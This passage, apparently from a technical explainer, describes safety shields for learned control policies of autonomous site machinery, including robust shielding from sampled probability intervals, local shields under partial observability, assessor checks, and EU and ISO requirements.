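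The theory also assumes that idle machines do not get in the way of working ones. This is true in the maze, where pieces can share a square and the team works on one event at a time, but not on a site where a parked loader can block a narrow passage. Contracts of this kind could still be useful alongside a shield, with the shield preventing collisions and the contracts specifying how reliably the work gets done.

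### When nobody knows the probabilities

The methods above assume that the designers can specify the exact probability of each outcome. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead try every action in every state many times and use the results to calculate an interval for each probability. The shield then has to keep the risk below the limit for every combination of probabilities within these intervals.

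The method uses a budget for the remaining risk. Before each step, the policy chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the action and these budgets if the expected budget after the step, calculated with the worst-case probabilities, is no larger than the current budget.

Suppose the risk budget is 1%, and the next step leads either to flat ground or to a slope. Based on the data, the probability of the slope is between 10% and 20%, with a best estimate of 15%. If flat ground gets no budget, the slope can get 5%, because even if the slope's probability is 20%, the total risk is 20% × 5% = 1%. A shield that used the best estimate would allow the slope 6.7%, since 15% × 6.7% is also about 1%. If the true probability is 20%, that shield has permitted a policy with a risk of 1.3%, which is over the limit.

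The budget also avoids the problem with places A and B. The policy specifies in advance how it divides the risk between them, so the shield does not have to infer what would have happened in the other place. This lets Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their shield enforces the limit and still allows every policy that is safe for the whole set of models. Heck and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns shields that receive only the policy's choices.

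### What 95% confidence means

In the experiments, the intervals had an overall confidence of 95%, meaning there is at least a 95% chance that all the true probabilities lie inside them. If they do, every policy that follows the shield stays within the risk limit. The other 5% is the chance that the data were misleading, not the share of runs that go wrong. If the data were misleading, the actual risk may be above the limit in every run that uses this shield.

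Reaching 95% confidence overall requires much higher confidence in each interval. One machine in the charger example has 15 states and up to three actions, which makes 15 × 3 × 15 = 675 conceivable transitions, so each interval needs about 99.993%. If 1,000 attempts to move produce no slip, the interval for the probability of slipping still reaches 1.0%. After 20,000 attempts without a slip, it reaches 0.05%.

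Data alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible, because the margin of error on its probability never shrinks to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the list of possible outcomes is known, or that every possible outcome has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 1,000 attempts per state and action without a given outcome, such as a robot slipping, are enough to rule it out. If the minimum is one in a million, it takes about ten million attempts. The method therefore handles uncertain probabilities well, but does little about rare events that nobody has thought of.

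The researchers tested the shields on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the required level of safety. Shields based on best estimates often missed it when data were scarce, although they frequently earned more reward. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could guarantee the limit. With many samples, the rewards came close to those of a shield with perfect knowledge. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

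All the samples came from a simulator. If the simulator misrepresents the site, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. The method also covers only a single learner so far, and the researchers list games with several players as future work.

### When a machine cannot see enough

Machines with local shields can also lack information about the current situation on the site. Each machine works out its mask from its own observations, which may fit several situations. The local shields of Yang and Yoshida list every situation consistent with what a machine has observed so far, and permit an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. If no action qualifies, the shield reports a failure.

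Yang and Yoshida tested this with robots that moved at random on small grids. In the hardest case, three robots shared a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, which left seven free cells:

| Shield | How far each robot sees | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
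| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The shields prevented every collision, but the cautious one did so mostly by keeping the robots still. The permissive shield let them work, but with many failures. Letting the robots see one cell further removed almost all of these failures, so in this test a better sensor helped more than a stricter shield could have.

A shield failure does not count as a collision in this table, but it leaves the robot without a permitted action. The robot then needs a fallback that is safe even though it does not know exactly where the others are. Without such a fallback, the zeros in the collision column make the system look safer than it is.

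### What an assessor needs besides the proof

Whoever approves such a site can check the proof with software, but checking whether the model matches the site is harder. The designers should therefore hand over a list of every assumption in the model, with its numerical limit, the test that supports it and the alarm that goes off when it fails. For the late messages above, an entry could read "no position report is older than 0.8 seconds", followed by measurements from the site's radio network and the rule that a machine stops when a report is overdue.

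The assessor can then compare recorded runs with the model, step by step. Any recorded step the model does not allow shows a fault in the model, even if nobody was in danger. If such a step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each decision, 30,000 recorded decisions have a 95% chance of including it at least once. But the recordings cover only the situations that the current policies lead to, so after retraining, the machines may reach states that nobody has compared with the model.

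Some assumptions fail too rarely to show up in recordings, so the assessor has to break them on purpose. The assessor could cover a sensor, delay messages, stop a machine at the charger and send a dummy across the loader's path. These tests should show that the alarm goes off and that the fallback works while the other machines are still moving.

In the European Union, machinery must also comply with Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The published text says the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but an amendment could change this date, so manufacturers should check the consolidated text. Under the regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an independent body must take part in the assessment. A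 shield that stays fixed after approval should be easier to defend under these rules than one that keeps growing during operation, even if the policies behind them were learned in the same way.

For construction and mining, the most relevant standard is ISO 17757, on the safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous machine systems. Its second edition dates from 2019, but ISO reviews its standards regularly, so an assessor has to confirm which edition is in force. The standard covers the machines and the systems and infrastructure they depend on, which would include the radio network and the orchestrator. Both the regulation and the standard are based on a risk assessment of the actual machinery and its use. A proof about a model can support that assessment for the hazards included in the model, but the manufacturer has to handle the rest by other means.
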